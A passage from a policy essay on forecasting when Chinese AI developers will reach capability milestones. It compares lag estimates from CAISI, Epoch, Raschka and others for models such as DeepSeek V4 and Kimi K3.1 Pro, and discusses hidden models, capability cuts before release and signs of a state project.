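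$$t = \frac{\theta - C_0}{g}$$

months, so raising the threshold by d points delays the date by d/g months. If the rival gains one point a month, moving the threshold by three points moves the date by three months. If it gains half a point, the same change moves the date by six. An error in measuring today's capability has the same effect. The date is therefore least certain for a slow rival.

Task length gives a more concrete example. Suppose a rival's best model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person eight hours, and that this length doubles every six months. Suppose also that it succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long. These figures are invented, but the method is the usual one for time horizons.

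| Milestone | Months until 50 percent success | Months until 80 percent success |
|---|---|---|
| A day's work (8 hours) | 0 | 12 |
| A week's work (40 hours) | 14 | 26 |
| A month's work (167 hours) | 26 | 38 |

Someone could describe any of the six as "doing a professional's job", yet their dates run from today to more than three years away. All the dates come from the same model and trend, so better intelligence about the rival would not help an analyst choose among them.

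The nuclear calculation has this problem too, because experts disagree about how much uranium a bomb needs. But physics keeps the plausible amounts within a fairly small range, and everyone can use the IAEA's number. There is no similar basis for setting the AI milestone at a week-long task rather than a month-long one.

AI skills also reach their thresholds at different times. In AGI Society's comparison, Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and only 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. By September 2026, Astra had therefore reached a milestone of 70 percent on at least one of these tests, but not one of 70 percent on all three. Averaging the scores wouldn't settle which milestone to use, because they are not on a common scale.

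Progress looks less smooth than the formula implies because the public sees it one release at a time. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, Astra would have met any threshold from 50 to 62 percent on the same date, but a threshold of 65 percent would have required a later model. A small change in the threshold may therefore leave the date unchanged or move it by the whole gap between two releases.

### What a sharp event can show

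Some AI achievements do happen on a particular day. In September 2026, within days of the AGI announcements, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A proof checker verifies every step, so nobody has to trust the company or judge how intelligent the system is. In this respect a proof is even better than a nuclear test, because it can't partly succeed the way a test with a disappointing yield does.

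A proof shows that somebody had a system capable of finding it by the date of the proof, but not when the system first became capable, how many attempts failed or how well it does other work. It may not show which model found it either. For example, an internal OpenAI model stronger than Astra found the Navier–Stokes proof, and Astra then helped to formalise and verify it.

GPT-5.6 Sol shows how little a single achievement may reveal about general ability. It had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks of points and lines that had been open for decades, yet it scored so poorly on ARC-AGI-3 that OpenAI was puzzled. The company traced much of the trouble to two settings. An observer who had seen only the proof or only the puzzle score would not have expected the other.

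A successful cyber operation is weaker evidence, because investigators may be unable to tell how much of the work people did or whose model they used. A Chinese group could carry out an impressive attack with an American model. Controlled demonstrations are more informative, especially when the model's weights are open. Epoch AI could test GLM-5.3's hacking skills for itself, and anyone who doubts the result can download the model and repeat the test.

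The absence of such an event is weak evidence about a rival's progress. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that other countries would try to hide any breakthrough that gave them a strategic advantage, so the lack of public discoveries should not be reassuring. A state can also decline to announce a nuclear test, but others will probably detect the explosion. A model could find a new way to break codes without leaving any trace outside the data centre.

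### Writing a question that someone can settle

Financial contracts offer a useful model. The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* explains that catastrophe bonds, which pass the cost of disasters to investors, have moved towards triggers such as the wind speed at a particular place. Companies buying experimental drugs often make part of the price depend on whether the US regulator approves the drug by a set date. Both kinds of trigger leave little to argue about. A forecaster asking about a rival's AI can follow similar rules:

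1. Start with the decision the forecast is for. A minister responsible for power grids needs a question about hacking, and a score in mathematics is a poor substitute.
2. Name an observable event and the organisation whose published result will settle the question.
3. Specify the version of the test, the harness, the budget and the number of attempts.
4. Say which models count. A forecast of what a rival can build should exclude stolen weights and lightly modified foreign models, but a forecast of what it can do should include them.
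5. Separate the date of the capability from the date of the announcement, because a developer may have had the model for months before anyone tested it.
6. Ask about several thresholds and several skills. If the answers are two years apart, report that range instead of picking one date.
7. Decide beforehand what happens if the answers to the test leak or its owner withdraws it. Cancelling the question is usually better than letting someone improvise a replacement.

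For example, a forecaster could replace "When will China match GPT-6 Astra?" with "By 31 December 2027, will ARC Prize publish a score of at least 62.7 percent on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 test, using its standard harness and costing no more than $26,000, for a model trained by a company headquartered in China?" Those are the score and cost ARC Prize reported for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

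Two honest observers should give the same answer to that question on 1 January 2028. The question covers only one kind of ability, so the forecaster would want similar ones about hacking, programming and research. Even if the answer were no, a Chinese company might have a model that was good enough but that it had never submitted for testing.

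## What public models and benchmarks reveal about a rival

In 1949 American analysts could study Soviet ore and calcium but not a Soviet bomb. Analysts of Chinese AI are much better placed because they can test the product. Anyone can download the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face. British and American government scientists published hacking tests of its predecessor, Kimi K3, a week after that model launched in July 2026 and before Moonshot was due to release its weights.

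Analysts can test what a rival's public model can do without knowing how many chips its developer has or how efficiently it uses them. But to forecast what the rival will build next, they can test only what it has already built and made available.

### Backward-looking and forward-looking lag

People who say that China is "seven months behind" usually mean a backward-looking lag: the leader reached China's current capability seven months ago. A forward-looking lag is how long China will need to reach the leader's current capability.

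Raschka compares models on the Progress Index, a combined benchmark score, and finds that DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind when it came out in January 2025. OpenAI had released o1-preview, a model of about the same level, the previous September. The backward-looking lag in January 2025 and the forward-looking lag in September 2024 were therefore both 130 days, but nobody could have known the forward-looking lag in September.

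Published figures are nearly all backward-looking, because an analyst only has to look up dates. Someone deciding how long a pause could safely last needs the forward-looking lag, which is a forecast. If the leader is G points ahead and gains g_L points a month, while the follower gains g_F, the two lags are

$$b = \frac{G}{g_L}, \qquad f = \frac{G}{g_F}$$

They are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives figures for both speeds, using METR's data on the length of task that models can complete about half the time. The best closed models can do tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models can, which is 0.8 of a doubling. Task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. So

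$$b = 0.8 \times 5.5 = 4.4 \text{ months}, \qquad f = 0.8 \times 3.9 \approx 3.1 \text{ months}$$

Mozilla reports only the first number. The second depends on open-weight developers continuing to improve faster than the companies they are following, which is doubtful if some of their speed comes from distilling those companies' models.

### How CAISI measured DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. In April 2026, it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI, 2026).

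To combine the results, CAISI used a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model i has a capability θ, each task j has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

CAISI knows only which tasks each model solved, so it estimates the model capabilities and task difficulties that best fit those results. Ho and colleagues used a similar method with whole benchmark scores to measure algorithmic progress.

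The formula makes two models easy to compare. The odds of success, meaning the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, are

$$\frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}} = e^{\theta_i - \delta_j}$$

If two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in capability. CAISI converts capability into points, with every 200 points tripling the odds. V4 scored 800. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The difference is 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds are higher by a factor of

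$$3^{460/200} \approx 12$$

What this means in practice depends on how hard the task is:

| V4's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 58 percent |
| 50 percent | 93 percent |
| 90 percent | 99 percent |

V4 nearly matches GPT-5.5 on easy tasks. It scored 90 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, against 96 percent for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in a different programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. A company can therefore make its model look close to the frontier, without falsifying anything, by reporting mostly easy tests.

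The factor of 12 applies to a single task. The odds on a whole benchmark usually differ by less, because a benchmark mixes tasks that both models solve easily with tasks that neither can solve. For example, GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and V4 scored 46 percent, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were just over four times V4's.

CAISI estimated V4's lag at about eight months because V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. The statistical uncertainty in V4's score is 28 points either way. American models had gained 460 points in the eight and a half months since GPT-5, or about 54 a month, so this uncertainty could change the estimated lag by only about two weeks either way.

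The choice of benchmarks matters far more. On the ones DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. That implies a gap of about two months, compared with CAISI's estimate of eight. CAISI's figure is more believable as an estimate of general ability because CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing the results and included tests whose questions DeepSeek was unlikely to have seen. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, so it was probably running the model properly.

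### Why the published lags differ

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It finds that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of only four months in early 2026. These averages cover different periods and different models, since some Chinese companies keep their best models closed and some open-weight models are American. The leading American open-weight model in December 2026 was Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka put 177 days behind the proprietary frontier, almost twice as far as the leading Chinese open-weight model.

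It is also hard to convert points into months. Epoch AI describes the four-month lag as a gap of 8 points on its capability index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But those two models came out more than eight months apart, so an analyst who used them to convert the 8 points into time would have estimated a lag twice as long as Epoch measured.

Results also depend on whether developers could have seen the questions. Across 17 benchmarks in the spring of 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by roughly 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Questions on the internet can end up in a model's training data by accident, and developers can also train a model on similar tasks until its score rises. The most likely explanation for the difference is that open-weight developers train more heavily for public tests. If so, the gap on real work may be even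 wider than on private tests, because developers train on the kinds of task that benchmarks tend to use.

Hosting could also explain lower scores on private tests. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often use outside hosting companies instead of a Chinese developer's own servers, and some of those companies run the models slightly badly. CAISI ran V4 itself, so this does not explain its result.

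Private tests do not always show a wide gap. *Kimi K3* (2026), by the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, describes a test of office work that uses only private files. K3 scored 1,543, behind only Claude Fable 5 (1,574) and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (1,501). But it was slow, averaging almost an hour per task, and it cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

A model's measured lag also depends on the subject tested. When CAISI tested K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, in November 2025, the model beat GPT-5 on one set of contest mathematics, by 93.1 percent to 91.8. But on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40 percent and GPT-5 scored 73.5. Any single figure for K2 Thinking's lag therefore depends on how much weight hacking is given relative to mathematics.

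Some well-known figures measure a gap in ratings rather than a lag in time. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one. The figure comes from a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Top ratings there were about 1,500, so 2.7 percent is about 40 points. At that gap, people preferred the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. That is a small advantage, but many of the questions people ask a chatbot are easy enough for both models to answer well. The percentage means very little, because the zero on the leaderboard's scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change how often people preferred one model to another, but it would shrink the gap to 1.6 percent.

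### Kimi K3 on several scales at once

Kimi K3 is a good test of the methods because many people measured it within a few weeks. Moonshot announced it on 16 July 2026 with results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* judged that open models had not been this close to the frontier since DeepSeek's R1.

scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, was more sceptical. This pseudonymous analyst noted that 24 of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks tested either vision or work as an agent, while none tested hacking or biology and hardly any tested advanced mathematics. Other measures of K3 gave quite different lags:

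| Measure | Closest American models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Progress Index | A model 95 days older than K3's weights | 3.1 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| FrontierMath | Still below GPT-5.2 Pro | More than 7 |

The Intelligence Index gives the shortest lag partly because it gives heavy weight to tasks K3 does well. Agentic work and short coding problems make up 58 percent of it, according to scaling01, who regards the index as a measure of everyday usefulness. Epoch's index instead estimates the difficulty of each benchmark from the data, much as CAISI does for individual tasks. That makes it a better guide to general capability, though it still depends on which benchmarks people have run.

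Two rows give a range because K3's score fell between those of two American models. The lag is longer when counted back to the weaker, older model than to the stronger, newer one. Raschka always counts back to the first model that matched or beat the follower, so his method tends to give short lags. One can also fit a trend line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines, which gave 2.9 months on the Intelligence Index and 6.1 on Epoch's. A trend line is less sensitive to one lucky release, but it will be slow to show a real change of pace.

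The analyst also estimated when China would match Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest American model then known to the public. On Epoch's scale, K3 scored about 155.5 and Mythos Preview about 161. Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 points a year, and at that rate it would close the 5.5-point gap in nearly five months. Moonshot's fitted trend gave 23 December 2026, and the slower trend for Chinese developers as a whole gave March 2027.

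In the article, scaling01 gives these dates as forward-looking gaps of about 8.6 and 11 months, with an overall range of roughly 7 to 12 for individual developers, counted from the launch of Mythos Preview on 7 April. That is a reasonable way to measure the interval between two launches, but when the article came out in mid-July, 23 December was only about five months away. A minister who heard "nearly nine months" then might have thought there was much more time left than the forecast implied. Counting from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, gives ten months.

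The gap was widest in hacking. Earlier in the summer, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. One of them, GLM-5.2, matched a model four months older on short tasks and one almost seven months older on a long simulated attack. AISI warned that these gaps did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

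K3 had not repeated them by July. In a joint test, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) gave it 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and measured how far it got towards exploiting each one. The Decoder reports that K3 scored 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models. K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the American models did in an average of 20 of the 41 cases. On a simulated corporate network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack, and the best American models completed 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

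The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison is therefore a fair guide to what each country's developers can build, but it overstates the gap for a criminal choosing between publicly available models, because the American ones would refuse some of the work.

### The newest figures, for Kimi K3.1 Pro

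In October 2026 Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, which is the same basic model as K3 with much more reinforcement learning. Willison gives its launch score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index as 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both on 53. K3 had scored 57 in July, but Artificial Analysis changes the tests between versions of the index, so K3.1 Pro's lower score doesn't reflect a decline.

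By 4 December it was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap had been three points six weeks earlier, and it grew mostly because American companies released better models.

On the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time, K3.1 Pro scores 337. Raschka finds that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level by 1 September. Three different lags follow from that date:

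| Date | What happened | Days behind |
|---|---|---|
| 23 October | Moonshot began selling access to the model | 52 |
| 4 November | Moonshot released the weights | 64 |
| 3 December | Raschka published his comparison | 93 |

The lag grows by one day every day until the follower releases something better, then drops, so measuring it on release day gives the lowest figure. If no Chinese company improved on K3.1 Pro for six months after its weights came out, the lag would average about 155 days, or five months, over that period, even though it was only two months on release day.

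An analyst who wants one current figure could start from Raschka's three months and adjust upward, because his index and method tend to give short lags. Epoch's index gave a lag about two months longer for K3. If the same is true of K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model was probably three to five months behind the best released American model in early December 2026. It may well have been further behind in hacking or advanced mathematics.

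Progress Index scores also allow a rough estimate of when a Chinese developer could match Claude Fable 5.2. The model led the index on 3 December with 368 points, 31 more than K3.1 Pro. The American frontier had gained at most 45 points in the five months before Fable 5.2 came out in November. At that pace, a Chinese developer would need at least three and a half months to close the gap, so it would catch up no earlier than mid-March 2027.

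### Abilities removed before release

A developer can also deliberately weaken a model before publishing it. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot reduced its model's hacking ability. The company noticed that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. It traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, and removed both from the version it planned to release.

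Moonshot then compared the two versions on an internal test that used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The version trained on the security material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81 percent. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives K3's score as 33 percent. Removing the material therefore reduced the improvement since K3 by only about a sixth.

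The cut could still lead a forecaster who tests only the released model to think Moonshot is a couple of months further behind in hacking than it is. Going from 81 to 90.5 percent slightly more than doubles the odds of success. At the pace American models were improving on CAISI's scale, they would take two to three months to gain that much. This is a very rough estimate because the tests are different.

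Moonshot's disclosure is unusual. Another developer could make a similar cut without announcing it, and outsiders would see only a model that was rather poor at hacking. Selective release is sensible, and governments may want more of it, but it makes public tests less informative about the ability that worries them most. A state that wanted the missing skill could probably restore much of it by training the public weights on its own security data.

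### Models that nobody outside has tested

Published estimates of a rival's lag nearly always compare released models. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many of their employees no longer believe the strongest can be safely released. An unreleased OpenAI model found the Navier–Stokes proof, which is independent evidence that such models exist. In July, the analyst scaling01 had suspected that K3 looked close to the frontier only because the American companies were holding back their next generation. The analyst named Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, which both came out that September.

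A model can also improve a good deal without a new release. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview from different stages of development, and the later one completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack that no model had completed before. Outsiders would not have learned about the improvement if Anthropic had given AISI only the earlier version.

If the leader keeps its models private for h_L days before release, and the follower keeps its own private for h_F days, the lag between the dates when each side actually had the capability is

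$$\text{true lag} = \text{public lag} + h_L - h_F$$

Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before its limited launch. Moonshot was selling access to K3.1 Pro 12 days before it published the weights, so it must have had the model for at least that long. If Anthropic also had Fable 5.1 for 42 days before releasing it, the lag between the two companies having their models would be at most 94 days (64 + 42 − 12), compared with the public lag of 64. It would be shorter if Moonshot had finished K3.1 Pro well before October.

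Chinese companies also hold unreleased models, including the version of K3.1 Pro that scored 90.5 percent. They probably hold back less because they have less spare compute for models that earn nothing, and scaling01 thinks American companies' longer safety testing could add about a month to the gap. But the formula works only for models that are eventually released. If the leading American companies keep their best models for internal use, the lag between public models could disappear even as the real lag grew.

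The relevant lag therefore depends on the question. A company choosing which model to buy needs to know the gap between released models, but a government worried that China will overtake the United States in automated AI research needs to know the gap between internal models, because those are the ones used for the research.

Secret state programmes are harder still to assess, because a military laboratory that trains its own model publishes nothing for anyone to test. Public models show only the minimum that a government has available, since Chinese officials can download K3.1 Pro and train it further on classified material. To estimate the most a government could have, an analyst has to go back to counting chips and looking for data centres. It seems unlikely that either government is currently ahead of its own leading companies, which have more experience of training such models, but benchmark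 scores cannot confirm this.

### Evaluators with a stake in the result

Many of the people who measure the gap would benefit from a particular answer. Moonshot AI sells its models, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra by 65.7 percent to 58.2 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. Maier found that Moonshot ran its own model at maximum effort but took some competitors' scores from leaderboards and other companies' reports. On a test of financial documents, Moonshot gave a score of zero to competitors' runs that had looked up the answers online. Maier considers that rule reasonable but points out that Moonshot both applied it and benefited from it.

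CAISI has a possible conflict of interest too, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls on AI chips. It's unclear which way this would bias the results, since officials could cite a long lag as proof that the controls work or a short one as a reason to tighten them. CAISI also reported a result that favoured DeepSeek, finding V4 cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of the seven benchmarks for which it compared costs.

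Mozilla campaigns for open-source AI, so readers might expect it to find a small gap. Its estimate of 4.4 months is close to Epoch's four, which is mildly reassuring, although both estimates could lack the same information about private models.

Outsiders can check Moonshot's coding scores by running K3.1 Pro themselves, but they cannot check its hacking comparison because Moonshot has released neither the test nor the more capable version of the model.

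## Many companies and no single decision to build

The sixth condition for a breakout estimate is that one actor controls the programme and decides whether to break out. A nuclear breakout starts on the day a government orders its plants to make weapons-grade uranium. Iran's breakout time fell to days without anyone giving that order, so nuclear analysts assess a state's capability separately from its intent.

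Chinese AI companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba train better models to win customers, without waiting for a government order. Each new model brings China closer to whatever milestone an analyst has chosen. Since the companies are already working towards it, it makes little sense to ask how long they would take if they tried. A forecaster has to estimate how fast the industry is moving and, separately, how likely the government is to take charge of it and what difference that would make.

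### Progress without a strategic purpose

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a commercial cycle among Chinese developers. Most of them publish their models and charge much less than foreign competitors for their best products, which attracts users. Those users' work helps improve the models, and better models attract more users. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. The cycle can continue even if nobody in government wants a weapon.

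Dangerous capabilities can also arise without anyone deciding to build them. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, for example, gained some of its hacking skill from general training data. Operators of a reactor fuel plant, by contrast, do not produce weapons-grade uranium by accident.

Capability is a worse guide to intent in AI than in the nuclear case. Uranium enriched to 60 percent has almost no civilian use, so analysts could learn something about Iran's leaders from the decision to make it. They can learn very little about China's leaders from a Chinese model that hacks well, because a company may produce one while trying to build a good programming assistant to sell.

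Money can matter more to the forecast than policy. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Congress that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average per company of about nine times Alibaba's yearly rate. If investors became less willing to fund Chinese AI companies, a milestone could slip by months without any change in government policy.

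The number of companies matters too. Suppose five companies each have a 20 percent chance of reaching a milestone within a year. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

The true figure would be lower, because Chinese developers share methods and face the same chip shortage. Still, analysts should usually forecast an earlier date for the first Chinese company to reach a milestone than for any company they could name in advance.

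### Which rival the forecast is about

"China" can mean its best company, all its companies together or its armed forces, and the answer may differ for each. The best company may not have the most chips. Moonshot, for example, has the leading open-weight model but rents the chips it trains on.

China's official AI computing capacity was 1,882 exaflops at the end of March 2026 (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second), according to Cheng's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) gives 2,185 exaflops for the end of June, an increase of 16 percent. The national total helps to show how widely the country could use AI, but no company can train a model on all of that capacity.

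The armed forces can download any public model, but learning to use it well may take them much longer. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) contrasts narrow military inventions such as nuclear weapons with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, whose military effects are broad and delayed. An army has to reorganise its supply, maintenance and planning around such a technology before it gets most of the benefit. The delay could be much shorter for hacking, because a small intelligence unit can use a single copy of a model without waiting for the rest of the army to reorganise.

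### Several races at once

A forecaster also has to ask whether the rival is trying to reach the chosen milestone. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan argues that Americans are preoccupied with reaching AGI, while Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products.

Efficiency means getting more from limited chips, such as by storing each of a model's weights in 4 bits so the model needs less memory. On adoption, Chan points out that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads from Hugging Face, and that Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Qwen. The physical products include cars, robots, and phones that can operate apps for their owners. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

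Chan attributes these priorities partly to necessity, because Chinese companies lack the chips and capital to compete on scale, and partly to government policy. He told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. *Embodied AI* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025) similarly finds that Chinese leaders expect real dominance in AI to come from machines that act on their own in the physical world. But in *The China Debate We're Not Having* (Kuo, 2026), Selina Xu, who works on China and AI policy for the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, said it was unclear whether China was racing towards AGI or believed that reaching it would bring a permanent advantage.

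If Chan is right, the gap between the two countries varies by field. China could be several months behind in hacking but ahead in making robots, so a minister would need to know which of these a forecast covered.

However, his argument is more useful for forecasting how the Chinese economy will use AI than for forecasting how good the best Chinese model will be. Chan mentions DeepSeek's founder and Alibaba's chief executive as exceptions who do talk about AGI. American Affairs adds the heads of Moonshot and Zhipu (now Z.ai), who have both said their mission is to reach AGI by scaling up language models. These four companies make most of the Chinese models closest to the American frontier. Their plans probably affect the date more than what ministers want, at least while the companies can raise money and get chips. The efficiency race also helps them by reducing the compute they need.

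### Ding's argument about diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, questions whether the date of a breakthrough matters as much as forecasters assume. He told Kuo (2025), in *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, that several advanced economies competed to make the main inventions of past industrial revolutions. The country that came out ahead was the one that spread a general-purpose technology across its whole economy, mostly by training large numbers of ordinary engineers to use it.

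Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told senators that China had a "diffusion deficit". He split the measures in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into those that reflect making breakthroughs and those that reflect spreading them, then averaged each country's world ranking:

| | Making breakthroughs | Spreading them |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |
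| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |

China nearly matched the United States at making breakthroughs but was 20 places behind at spreading them. Ding thinks analysts overestimated the Soviet Union after the war because they looked only at its inventions.

Ding's evidence on China is getting old, and newer figures are more favourable to China. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* includes a McKinsey survey in which 56 percent of organisations in Greater China used AI, against 57 percent in North America. Chinese factories had 2.03 million robots in operation in 2024, while American factories had 394,000. Neither comparison refutes Ding, because an organisation can say it uses AI when only a few employees have a chatbot, and China has far more factory workers than the United States. But an analyst should not assume that the 2020 deficit still exists.

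Ding suggests in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that AI may not have much effect on national power for ten years or more. If so, being three months ahead or behind in 2026 matters little to the balance of economic power, and knowing the breakout date precisely would matter little too.

Ding told the senators that his argument concerned economic growth and had less bearing on military power, where who invents something first may deserve more attention. The argument also seems weak for automated AI research, because a model that speeds up research has to spread through only one company to make a difference. Ding gives forecasters a good reason to spend less effort on milestones such as "matches an average office worker", but not to ignore when the most dangerous capabilities might arrive.

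### If the state took over

A government could still create a single decision-maker by making companies pool their chips, paying for a secret project or nationalising a leading developer. Such an order would resemble a breakout decision, but it would bring forward AI capabilities that were coming anyway.

Suppose a company would reach a milestone in T months at its current pace. The government takes s months to set up a project, during which the company carries on as before, and progress is then m times as fast. The milestone arrives after

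$$t = s + \frac{T - s}{m}$$

months. Berg and Ho estimate that an American national project could have at least four times the compute of the largest existing one. If a Chinese project gained as much and had the same amount of research labour, Tadepalli's formula would make its software progress about 1.9 times as fast. With three months of preparation, a milestone 12 months away would arrive in about eight, and one 36 months away in about 21. The project would make no difference to a milestone less than three months away.

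These figures are only illustrative. They leave out the larger final training run that pooled chips would allow, and they assume that merging rival teams and incompatible chips would cause no delay. On these figures, an analyst who did not know about the decision to start the project would be wrong by about four months on the nearer milestone and 15 months on the further one. In the nuclear case, a state does not get a bomb at all unless it decides to build one.

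The Chinese government is learning where the country's chips are. According to Cheng, a real-time national database already covers about 70 percent of the country's computing resources. The network is meant to start coordinating tasks among selected participants over the next five years, but letting work move freely between providers could take another decade or two. The stated purpose is civilian, and officials told China Daily that they want to make computing power affordable for small businesses. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*, sees an effort to get more out of scarce chips. A secret project would not need the finished network, because officials could use the database to find a few large clusters and requisition them.

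China's clearest centralised effort is in chipmaking. Chan describes a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to make the country largely self-sufficient in semiconductors, with Huawei coordinating the factories and equipment makers. This is closer to a national programme to build centrifuges than to a decision to make a bomb, but it shows that the government can organise an industry around one goal when it considers that important enough.

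Some analysts believe the government is already doing this for AGI. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* calls AGI a top priority within an increasingly centralised planning system. Its main example is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city government and the science ministry support. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes another state-backed route to AGI, in which AI agents learn by interacting with the real world. Officials plan to extend this approach from Wuhan to the rest of the country.

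The Chinese state funds AGI research, but this has not put one body in charge of the country's best models, which still come from competing companies. In an earlier paper, *Techno-industrial Policy for New Infrastructure*, Ding found that China's AI policy did not fit the usual picture of a few national champions and heavy military demand. The Wuhan project still deserves attention because, if learning from the physical world turned out to be a better route to AGI, analysts who watched only language models could miss it, as earlier analysts missed Iraq's calutrons.

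### Signs of a secret project

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb. An analyst looking for a secret AI project could similarly watch for leading researchers going quiet, chips moving to a single user and companies no longer releasing models. Something like each of these happened in China in 2025 and 2026, though every case has a more ordinary explanation.

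TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* (2025) summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report that officials were rationing the output of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and directing it to Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *China officials overseeing allocation of high-end AI chips, prioritizing homegrown options* adds that officials were overseeing who got the remaining high-end chips. This is central control, but Huawei supplies chips to many customers, so giving it priority doesn't concentrate computing power in one laboratory. A much stronger sign of concentration would be Alibaba or ByteDance giving up working clusters to a user that nobody would identify.

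In May 2026, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that leading AI staff at private companies in China needed official approval to go abroad, but could not verify it (*China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026). In September, the government introduced exit bans for people it considered a danger to industrial or technological security, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Later that month, Bloomberg's sources said the approval rule now covered some executives' spouses and children, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026).

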